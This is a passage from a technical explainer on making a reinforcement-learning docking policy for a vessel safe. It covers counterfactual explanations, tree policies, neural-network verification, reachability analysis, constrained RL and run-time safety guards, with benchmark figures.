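In the preliminary study, the tree and the network differed most when the PPO policy was failing, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large difference could alert an overseer. However, the tree's errors were usually largest at the start of an episode, far from the harbour, so such an alarm would also go off when nothing was wrong. Before using it, an engineer would have to count how many failures it preceded and how many false alarms it gave.

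### Asking what would have changed the command

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently. For the invented leaf, it might read: "If the forward speed had been 0.4 m/s instead of 0.9, the thruster would have pushed forward with 12 kN." *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses the 312-leaf tree to find such situations for the docking policy.

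The program starts from the leaf that contains the present state and moves outwards through neighbouring leaves, searching each for a state that is close to the present one but has a very different command. It then runs the network on that state and reports the network's command instead of the tree's, which partly answers the objection that a tree describes only itself. The search still relies on the tree to find the state, so it may miss a smaller change that would alter the command just as much.

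Over 250 states, an explanation took 0.036 seconds on average on a laptop processor. At that speed, the operator's reading time is the limit.

The suggested situation may be physically impossible. The same study also covered a pendulum whose inputs included the two coordinates of its tip. Changing only one coordinate almost always puts the tip somewhere the rod cannot reach. The docking vessel has a similar problem, because the nearest obstacle cannot move 20 m away while the berth stays where it is. Gjærum and colleagues recommend replacing dependent inputs with independent ones, such as the pendulum's angle, or giving the search program the relation between them. (Anyone programming the search should check the printed formula, whose signs reward changing many inputs at once, although the text asks for few.)

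### Whether explanations help operators

Gjærum and colleagues designed a simpler display for operators. It shows the vessel in the harbour and the forces from its thrusters, and it groups the inputs into distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. For each group, the program adds up the sizes of the shares over all five commands.

Adding the absolute values of the attributions discards their signs, so velocity could show high importance both for a vessel braking because it is fast and for one speeding up because it is slow. Gjærum and colleagues warn that high importance for velocity does not mean high velocity. The two are easy to confuse in 20 seconds.

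They did not test the display with seafarers and list this as future work, so there is no evidence yet that it improves an operator's decisions. It could make them worse. Gjærum's thesis describes two errors that come from not understanding a controller: distrusting one that works and trusting one that does not. A display that always gives a plausible reason could encourage the second error. A test could show operators recorded dockings, some heading for contact, with and without the explanations, and count missed and needless interventions.

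### Policies that people can read

Gjærum and colleagues argue that using a tree to steer the vessel would remove the gap between the explanation and the controller, but they add that the PPO policy still performs better than their trees. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a study of another PPO-style task for vessels, also suggests that trees could replace the network if an expert is satisfied with their behaviour.

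 It found the tree's attributions comparable to SHAP's, which is encouraging but does not show that either set is right.

VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), extracts a decision tree that can replace the network. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), the current tree chooses the actions while the trained network supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The program adds these states, paired with the network's actions, to its data and builds a new tree. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight. Because the current tree chooses the actions, the data include the states that its own mistakes lead to.

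VIPER has drawbacks for a vessel. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it handles only discrete actions, and its deep trees can be traced rule by rule but are too large for a person to work through. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not give the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree cannot represent the original policy well.

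The alternative is to train the tree directly. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this is hard because a tree is a set of nested if-then rules, which gradient descent cannot adjust smoothly. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* with a method called SYMPOL. It uses the hard rules to choose actions, but ignores the rounding that produces them when it calculates the gradient. PPO then trains the tree much as it trains a neural network, and the critic is still an ordinary neural network. For continuous commands, each leaf holds a fixed mean.

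They trained each method for a million steps on five standard control tasks and averaged 25 test episodes. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Neural network | Tree trained with PPO | Tree copied from the network, up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 95 | 94 | 96 |
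| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |

The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, and the copied ones 292. The smaller trees did about as well as the network on three tasks but far worse at landing the spacecraft, the task most like docking. Marton and colleagues caution that the method may not be ideal for tasks that model physical relationships. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a later account of SYMPOL, lists the same scores.

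Their best argument for readable policies comes from a fault they found by reading one. In a simple grid world, a tree reliably reached the goal without stepping into lava. Its rules showed that it had only learned to follow the wall, which worked because the goal was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did the unreadable policies. Retraining with random layouts fixed the fault. Testing with a moved goal would have exposed it too, but the researchers knew to run that test because they had read the tree.

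Trees with fixed values in their leaves are a poor choice for docking. Such a tree needs about 24 leaves, for one input alone, to follow a thrust that rises steadily from −70 to 100 kN to within 3.5 kN, while a single linear formula follows it exactly. This probably helps to explain why the linear model trees followed the docking policy so closely. If a linear model tree were good enough to steer, engineers could also add the harbour speed limit as a test at the top of the tree that commands braking above the limit.

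## Proving properties of the policy

Even 30,000 dockings without a failure leave most of a vessel's possible states untested, whereas a proof covers every state within its bounds. Engineers try to prove two kinds of property. An *output property* concerns the network alone, for example that neither stern thruster pushes the docking vessel forward whenever it is within 20 m of the berth and moving faster than 0.8 m/s. A *closed-loop property* concerns the machine that the network steers, for example that a vessel starting anywhere in a stated region never touches the quay. Closed-loop properties are much harder to prove. Unlike output properties, they require a model of the vessel, because each command changes what the policy observes next.

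### Bounding a network's output

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

output = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, as in the docking policy's hidden units. The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it never exceeds 1. A *verifier*, a program that checks networks, has to find this limit from the weights.

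The method that needs the least computation, *interval bounds*, passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's value lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's value has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is correct but twice the true maximum. The two units cannot both reach 1, because x₁ would have to exceed x₂ while x₂ exceeded x₁, but the method does not account for the units sharing their inputs.

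*Linear relaxation* keeps that record. It replaces each relu with straight lines that lie above and below it. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 is never below relu(z), so

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact, which is rare in larger networks. When x₁ equals x₂, the true output is 0, but the relaxation gives only an upper bound of 1. A later layer that uses this output starts from that loose bound and adds further error.

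*Branching* removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the output is x₂ − x₁, again at most 1. The network is linear within each case, so even interval bounds give the right answer.

Most strong verifiers combine these methods. They compute bounds for the whole region and stop if the bounds satisfy the property. Otherwise they split the region, either on the sign of one unit or by halving the range of one input, and try again on each part. They also search for a *counterexample*, an input in the region that breaks the property, because one is enough to disprove the property.

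### Why the cost grows

A network with n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. The docking policy has 800 hidden units, which could require up to 2⁸⁰⁰ cases, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, if all of them were undecided. Verification is possible only because good bounds settle most cases in large groups.

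The width of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. If x₁ in the example ranged only from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.4, x₁ − x₂ would always be positive, so the second unit would always be 0 and interval bounds would give the exact maximum without branching. In a narrow region the inputs to most units stay on one side of zero, while a wide region leaves the sign of many undecided.

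Splitting the inputs instead of the units can also take a long time. Splitting each of the docking policy's eight working inputs into 10 parts makes 100 million boxes, which would take about 28 hours to check at an assumed millisecond per box. With 20 parts per input, checking would take 256 times as long, or nearly ten months.

### From aircraft advisories to current verifiers

In the best-known early success, Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear problems. It lets some units temporarily break the relu rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into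 two cases only when necessary.

Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of about 10 to 20 units.

The same networks are now a routine benchmark. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, which show that the network can break the stated rule.

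The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear relaxation with branching on a graphics processor. One of the networks had 138 million parameters. These results somewhat overstate what the field's tools can do, because the entrants voted on which benchmarks to include and questions about very large networks usually concern small changes to one image. In a set of 60 questions about image classifiers, 36 were chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them or had taken more than 100 seconds. The tool settled 38 of the 60.

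A better comparison for the docking vessel's policy is a benchmark on a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network has about 203,000 parameters, somewhat more than the docking policy, but only four inputs. The benchmark tests whether the network's output stays within a margin of a given linear formula throughout a region of inputs. Several tools settled all 60 cases, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

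The same question applies to the linear model trees for the docking policy, because their average errors don't show how large the worst error is. A verifier could in principle find the largest possible error in each leaf, since each leaf covers a box-shaped region, the form verifiers handle best. The docking policy's four additional inputs would make this slower, and the leaves far from the berth may be too wide for the verifier to handle.

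### Following the machine over time

An output property does not cover what happens after the command. In *VerticalCAS*, a benchmark based on a related collision-avoidance system, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay out of a danger zone around an intruder for ten seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. With the same networks, two tools proved that the aircraft stayed safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration that the advisory allows, but found that it entered the zone if the pilot always chose the worst one.

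*Reachability analysis* answers questions of this kind by following a whole set of states instead of a single one. At each control step the tool

1. bounds the commands that the network can give for the states in the set,
2. computes every state that the machine could reach with those commands, using its equations of motion,
3. encloses the result in a shape that it can store, and starts again from there.

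If no set overlaps the unsafe region, the property holds for every starting state. A set must never be too small, so errors always make it larger, and the excess carries over to the next step.

Suppose a vessel's speed is between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s and the policy halves it at every step. The next speed is between 0.2 and 0.3 m/s. A crude tool would calculate that the reduction is also between 0.2 and 0.3 m/s, then subtract the two ranges as if they were independent, which gives 0.1 to 0.4 m/s. The true range is now half as wide as it was, while the computed one is 50% wider. After ten steps the true range is 0.0002 m/s wide and the computed one is 11.5 m/s wide, although the vessel has almost stopped.

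Current tools avoid most of this by storing each set as a formula in terms of the starting state, plus a small error term, which preserves the connection between speed and command. They also divide the starting region and analyse the pieces separately.

### What reachability tools can prove

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 benchmarks in July 2026. This selection gives an idea of the range.

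| Machine | Hidden layers | Training | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 of 20 units | from model predictive control | 50 | Proved by all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 3 of 64 | not stated | 50 | Proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 2 of 64 | ordinary reinforcement learning | 30 | Proved by two tools, in 135 s and 412 s |
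| Same robot | 2 of 64 | reinforcement learning on sets of states | 30 | Proved by all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | not stated | not stated | 500 | Proved by one tool, for a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | reinforcement learning | 40 | Not proved for the full starting region |

Reinforcement learning produced the controllers for only two of the 12 benchmarks, the robot and the spacecraft. The descriptions don't name the algorithm, so it is unclear whether either controller was trained with PPO. The spacecraft's network, with about 67,600 parameters, is the closest in size to a typical PPO policy. The training algorithm doesn't matter for the proof, since a verifier works on the finished weights.

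The training method can still make those weights easier or harder to verify. The engineers trained the second version of the robot's controller by updating its weights with sets of neighbouring states instead of single points. The tool CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds on this one. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training starts.

The spacecraft benchmark resembles the docking vessel most. The craft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target:

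speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys it. CORA's computed set nevertheless grew out of control, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of the limit. The starting region probably contributes too. Its nearest corner is 99 m from the target, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, and its highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. An enclosure error of less than 0.01 m/s is enough to spoil the proof. With the starting speeds halved, the margin is about 0.2 m/s.

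Sasaki and colleagues found that essentially the same cases were solved as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become faster. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) had still noted that verification results were improving from year to year. No controller in the benchmarks has more than a thousand units, so progress on small networks over short periods seems to have slowed well before reaching the scale of many practical controllers.

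### Certificates learned beside the policy

Another approach avoids following the machine through time. A *Lyapunov function* assigns a number V to each state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) < V(state)

If this holds throughout a region where V is below some constant, the machine can't leave the region, and under mild conditions it settles at the target. The proof therefore needs to examine only a single step rather than thousands. In the example of the slowing vessel, V = speed² works because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value.

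A *barrier certificate* does the same for safety. It is a function B that is negative in every unsafe state, and the proof must show that a state with B ≥ 0 always leads to another one with B ≥ 0. Take a vessel that can always slow down by 0.025 m/s every second, which lets it stop from 0.5 m/s within 5 m. With d the distance to the quay in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second, a suitable function is

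B = d − 20 v²

where 20 v² is the stopping distance. While the vessel is closing, B changes at the rate v · (40a − 1), where a is its deceleration. It therefore never falls below zero if the policy brakes at 0.025 m/s² or harder whenever B reaches zero. (A real check would need a small margin, because the policy acts only at intervals.) The closed-loop claim has become a claim about one command on one boundary, although it still relies on a model that converts thrust into deceleration. Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct commands while the machine is running.

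Few machines are simple enough for an engineer to write such a function by hand. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent it, penalising the network at states where it breaks the conditions. A verifier then looks for remaining violations, which can be used in further training. Nobody has to understand the certificate as long as the verifier can check it, so an opaque network is safe to use here.

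VNN-COMP 2026 included both kinds. In a benchmark of safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, three tools settled all 12 questions, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Each task comes with a roughly trained certificate and a refined one, which may account for the even split. The networks had only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

In the Lyapunov benchmark for a drone moving in a vertical plane, two verifiers settled all 80 questions and no other settled more than nine. Most verifiers therefore can't yet handle this kind of question reliably. The benchmark also uses a small network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so a proof applies to the approximation.

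### What a proof leaves out

A closed-loop proof holds only for the equations that the engineer supplied, and those may be wrong. If they give the docking vessel drag proportional to its speed, the proof doesn't cover a hull whose drag grows with the square of speed. Engineers can include model errors as bounded disturbances, but each one makes the computed sets larger. In one ARCH benchmark for a car-like vehicle, the disturbance to the acceleration is at most 0.0001.

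A proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and those may not include the one that matters. The proof that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close doesn't show that the turn it advises instead is correct. A vessel that provably never pushes forward near the berth might still swing its stern into a moored barge.

The proof covers the sensor readings that reach the network, which may be wrong. If the position measurement can be off by up to 2 m, the engineer can widen the input region by 2 m and prove the property again. This doesn't work for a frozen sensor, because its error has no known limit.

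Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round, so the computer on board may calculate differently from the verifier. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for this reason. Under the old tolerances, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The new rules require the counterexample's inputs to satisfy the stated limits exactly, and treat an output that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 as a borderline case.

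For the docking vessel, an error of 0.0001 on the network's output scale is about 8.5 newtons of thrust, which is negligible. In a network that picks the advisory with the lowest score, the same error could change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal. Proving the property with a margin allows for rounding errors but not for larger differences, such as wrong normalisation constants or a changed control rate. For example, the tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, and it found a violation on the pendulum benchmark. The other three tools proved the same property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds.

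The verifier can also have faults. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. SobolBox reports some properties as holding based on sampling, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. Vibecheck finished second and had no answers counted as incorrect, and its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An assessor should ask for agreement between independently written tools, or for a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

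### Two properties of the docking vessel

One property that a verifier could plausibly check today is that neither stern thruster pushes the vessel forward when it is close to the berth and moving too fast. The engineer would state a box of inputs, for example:

- berth 10 to 20 m ahead and at most 2 m to either side;
- heading within 5 degrees of the desired one;
- forward speed between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, with hardly any sideways motion or turning;
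- nearest obstacle 8 to 20 m away, roughly ahead;
- contact input set to 0.

The stern thrusters swivel at most 90 degrees either way, so a thruster with negative force can't push the vessel forward. Suppose the network's output stage is a hyperbolic tangent and the software maps its range linearly onto −70 to 100 kN. The force is then negative whenever the input to the hyperbolic tangent is below −0.178. The verifier has to show that this input stays below −0.178 for both stern thrusters everywhere in the box.

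Nobody has published this check, and the policy may well fail it, since its reward had no term for speed. A counterexample would give the engineer an exact state to run in the simulator. The counterexample might be harmless, because the box allows some combinations of berth and obstacle that don't exist in Trondheim, and because a thruster turned fully sideways can produce positive force without pushing the vessel forward. The engineer could then tighten the box or restate the property in terms of forward force.

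By contrast, no current tool could plausibly prove that the vessel will never touch the quay, whatever its starting point within 400 m. An episode lasts up to 2,500 steps, five times as long as the longest ARCH benchmark in the table, for which one tool succeeded only after shrinking the starting region. Even 40 steps were too many for a full proof for the spacecraft, whose network has fewer units than the docking policy. The model would also have to include the harbour's walls, because two of the policy's inputs describe the nearest obstacle. A barrier certificate might be easier, since the vessel's position, heading and speeds make up six state variables, which is within the range of the competition's certificate benchmark. However, the docking policy has at least 40 times as many parameters as the networks in that benchmark, so the engineer would probably have to train a much smaller policy.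 Even then, the proof would cover only a vessel in still air, because the simulator has no wind.

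## Keeping the machine within its limits

No current tool can prove that the docking vessel will never touch the quay, so engineers have to enforce that limit by other means. They can train the policy to keep the number of unsafe steps within a set limit, and they can install a run-time guard on board that can override unsafe commands.

### A budget for unsafe steps

The docking vessel's reward discourages contact with a fixed penalty of 600. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce a required level of safety. They recommend *constrained reinforcement learning*, which counts danger separately from reward. Each step has a cost, usually 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 if not, and training aims to

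maximise the average return, while keeping the average cost per episode ≤ d

where d is a budget that the engineer sets. For the docking vessel, the cost could be 1 for every step above the harbour speed limit, with a budget of 25 such steps per docking. An assessor can understand that number and argue with it, which is hard to do with a penalty of 600.

PPO follows the gradient of a single objective, so it needs the constraint in another form. *PPO-Lagrangian* trains a second critic to predict cost and computes a cost advantage, which is how much more cost an action led to than this critic expected. The clipped objective then uses

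combined advantage = reward advantage − λ · cost advantage

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a learned price of breaking the limit. After each batch the program adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. In this invented example, η is 0.02, d is 25 and λ starts at 0. The last column follows one fast approach command, with a reward advantage of +3 and a cost advantage of +2.

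| Batch | Average cost | λ after the update | Combined advantage of the fast command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 35 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |

From the second batch on, training discourages the fast command. By the fourth batch the vessel is within its budget, but λ has hardly fallen, so the cost keeps dropping to 10 and the vessel docks more slowly than necessary. Once λ drops below 1.5, training favours the fast command again, and the cost rises towards the budget and may exceed it.

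Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this swing with control theory. The update sums past errors, like the integral term in a cruise control, and an integral term alone tends to overshoot. They add proportional and derivative terms, which make the update a PID controller for the cost.

### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

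Most of the early evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. Ray and colleagues trained agents on its 18 constrained tasks, with three random seeds each. Each 1,000-step episode had a budget of 25 unsafe steps. The table gives each method's results as a percentage of plain PPO's.

| Method | Return | Cost over the whole of training | Cost above the budget at the end |
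|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 78.4% | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 26.5% | 1.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 24.5% | 2.6% |

Constrained policy optimisation, an extension of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at each update, kept most of the return but stayed well over budget. PPO-Lagrangian almost met the budget but lost three quarters of the return. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget by doing almost none of the task. Its return was practically zero, although plain PPO learned to control the same robot.

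In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on eight tasks, such as a humanoid moving under a low ceiling, each at three levels of difficulty. They used ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. The budget was again 25, and they called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes stayed below it. The table covers six of the eight methods.

| Method | Tasks within the budget | Highest return among the safe methods |
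|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from the reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| FOCOPS (limits each policy change and the expected cost) | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O (raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit) | 71% | 8 of 24 |

Only PPO-Lagrangian met every budget at the two harder levels, and it again earned little reward. The returns also depend heavily on ordinary PPO settings. On the box-pushing task, reducing the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of three of these methods from 25–34 to about 81.

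Researchers disagree about how much tuning the multiplier needs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the cost stayed close to the budget across most settings of PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that changing only the derivative gain raised the average cost on one task from about 35 to 121. *LOCU* (2026) found that the PID version tracked several limits at once steadily only in a narrow range of gains. These last two papers promote competing methods, whereas Tomilin and colleagues compared existing ones. However, Tomilin and colleagues tested a single limit with a great deal of simulated data. An engineer who wants separate limits on speed, distance and thruster force will probably need to spend time tuning the gains.

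Nearly all of this work has been done only in simulation. *PPO-EAL* (2026) is an exception. It tests a constrained form of PPO on limits such as speed, torque and contact force, then transfers a policy to a physical robot that assembles gears.

### Why an average does not protect one voyage

The budget applies to the average over many episodes. An average of 25 speeding steps per docking could mean 99 dockings with no speeding and one in which the vessel speeds for all 2,500 steps. If the cost counted collisions with the quay instead, a budget of 0.01 would permit an average of one collision per hundred dockings.

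In a simulated car task in *Saute RL* (2022), TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 16.65, which would satisfy a budget of 25, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 64 or more. The paper's own method, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an additional input, reduced the average to 0.22. But in the larger comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, a PPO version of this method met the budget in only 25% of tasks and mostly behaved like PPO without any constraint.

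Another response is to set the budget to zero, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) does when it compares methods by the probability that an episode is safe. The update above can then never lower λ, because the average cost can't be negative. Every accident therefore raises λ permanently, and the policy may stop attempting the task. A limit can also apply to each state separately, with a network that sets a different λ for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network also raises λ in safe states near hazards.

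All of these methods can make violations rarer but, like a reward penalty, they put no readable limit into the finished network. Ray and colleagues add that methods that don't store old data, such as PPO, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Enforcing a limit on a particular voyage therefore requires an onboard mechanism that works regardless of what the policy has learned.

### A guard with a backup controller

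The *Simplex* design, which dates from the 1990s, puts a run-time guard between an untrusted controller and the machine. It has three parts:

- a monitor, which estimates the machine's state from its sensors;
- a backup controller, which performs the task less well but is simple enough to verify;
- a switching rule, which chooses whose command goes to the actuators.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the rule as

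command = the policy's command, if it keeps the machine in the safe set
command = the backup's command, otherwise

The safe set must contain only states from which the backup can still prevent an accident. A vessel 1 m from the quay and closing at 0.5 m/s has not hit anything, but if no available command can stop it in time, it is already too late for the guard to intervene.

An engineer can define the set with a formula or have the guard compute it by simulation. In one of the study's tasks, balancing a pendulum, the guard simulates the policy's command for one step and then the backup for up to 100 steps, and it intervenes if the pendulum would leave its limits during the simulation. Simulation takes more computing, but the engineer doesn't have to find a formula.

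If the backup keeps the machine safe from every state in the set, and the rule never lets the machine leave the set, the machine stays within its limit however bad the policy is.

### A stopping-distance guard

Suppose the docking vessel closes on the quay at 0.5 m/s, can brake at 0.05 m/s², and needs 1 second between a measurement and the first braking force. Its stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25/0.1 = 3 m

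A guard that acts at 2.9 m acts too late. At every step, the switching rule compares the stopping distance with the measured distance to the quay, and the backup applies full reverse thrust. Solved for speed, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum of 0.95 m/s at 10 m from the quay and 0.27 m/s at 1 m.

Those figures assume perfect measurements and calm water. Each realistic allowance moves the point where the guard has to act further out.

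| Allowance, added one at a time | Distance at which the guard must act |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m |
| The true speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than measured | 4.2 m |
| Wind or current may reduce braking to 0.04 m/s² | 5.1 m |
| The quay may be 1 m nearer than measured | 6.1 m |

With all the allowances included, the rule permits no approach within about 1.2 m of the quay, so the vessel could never berth. The engineer therefore has to define the accident more precisely, for example as contact at more than 0.15 m/s if the fenders can absorb that. The guard can then always allow a measured speed of 0.05 m/s, because the true speed is then at most 0.15 m/s. The speed limit that Hamilton and colleagues enforced on a docking spacecraft, the same one as in the reachability benchmark, similarly allows 0.2 m/s at the dock.

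### Changing the command as little as possible

Full reverse thrust is a crude correction when the policy's command is only slightly wrong. A *command filter* instead looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's:

minimise the difference between the filtered command and the policy's command,
subject to a barrier condition that keeps the machine in the safe set

The barrier condition uses the same kind of function that engineers use as a safety certificate. Here, the condition allows a command only if the vessel can still stop afterwards.

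Suppose the quay is 3.6 m away, the vessel is closing at 0.5 m/s, and the policy commands an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² for one second. By the time the command takes effect, the quay is 3.1 m away. One second later, the vessel would be 2.575 m from the quay, moving at 0.55 m/s, and would need 3.025 m to stop. A Simplex guard would replace the command with full braking. A filter would reduce the acceleration to about 0.009 m/s², the largest value that leaves enough room to stop.

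The filter makes the ride smoother and disturbs the docking less. However, it lets the vessel run along the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the braking figure matters most. It must also solve a small optimisation problem at every step. A filter for all five thruster commands also needs a model of how they combine to push the vessel towards the quay.

### Training with the guard switched on

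An engineer can add the guard after training or keep it active throughout. To see what difference this makes, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies with PPO and SAC on the pendulum and on the docking spacecraft in two and three dimensions. They compared Simplex guards and filters, each using either a formula or simulation, and several ways of recording what the guard did. They trained each combination with ten seeds and tested every finished policy 100 times, with the guard on and off.

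The results below are for PPO on the two-dimensional docking task with Simplex guards. "Penalty" means the policy lost a little reward each time the guard intervened or, in the last row, each time the policy broke a limit.

| Training | Docked, guard on | Docked, guard off |
|---|---|---|
| Guard using simulation, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Guard using simulation, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Guard using a formula, no penalty | 85% | 83% |
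| Guard using a formula, penalty | 88% | 89% |
| No guard, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% |

In the top row, the policy had come to depend on the guard, probably in part because the program stored the policy's command with the reward that the guard's command had earned. If the policy commands full thrust but the guard brakes instead and earns a good reward, PPO makes full thrust more likely. Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising each intervention made dependence less likely but did not rule it out, and that the outcome varied from seed to seed.

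With the guard off, the policies in the third row broke a limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode, despite their high docking rate. Policies trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 565. A test of whether a policy depends on its guard should therefore count violations and interventions as well as completed tasks.

Replacing the policy's command with the guard's in the training data made PPO's results much worse, although it would seem to solve the recording problem. In the task in the table, none of the policies trained this way docked, with or without the guard. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the guard's interventions kept the policy from exploring. Another likely reason is that PPO's gradient is derived for commands that the policy itself drew at random.

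The researchers recommend training without a guard and penalising violations or, if training itself must be safe, using a guard with a penalty. Simplex guards led to better policies than filters, which the researchers attribute to more varied data, since a Simplex guard intervenes only at the last moment. They also conclude that PPO benefits more from a guard than SAC does. That comparison is weak, because SAC docked in at most 6% of tests in every configuration of the two-dimensional task with the formula-based guard. The researchers also note that the reward had been designed for PPO.

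Later work is more favourable to training with a guard. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a filter that blocks no more than necessary need not lower the performance the policy eventually reaches, and that even approximate filters can greatly reduce violations during training. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the guard worsened results on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor, and the last two strayed two to three times as far from their targets. The experiment did not test a policy trained with a guard and then run without it. The paper counts the policy's ability to use the guard in operation as an advantage.

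How often a policy relies on the guard matters even if the guard is always on. Suppose the guard fails to prevent contact in 1% of dangerous situations. A policy that gets into danger once in 1,000 dockings would then hit the quay once in 100,000 dockings on average, while a policy that needs the guard in half its dockings would hit it once in 200.

### A learned guard for a driving policy

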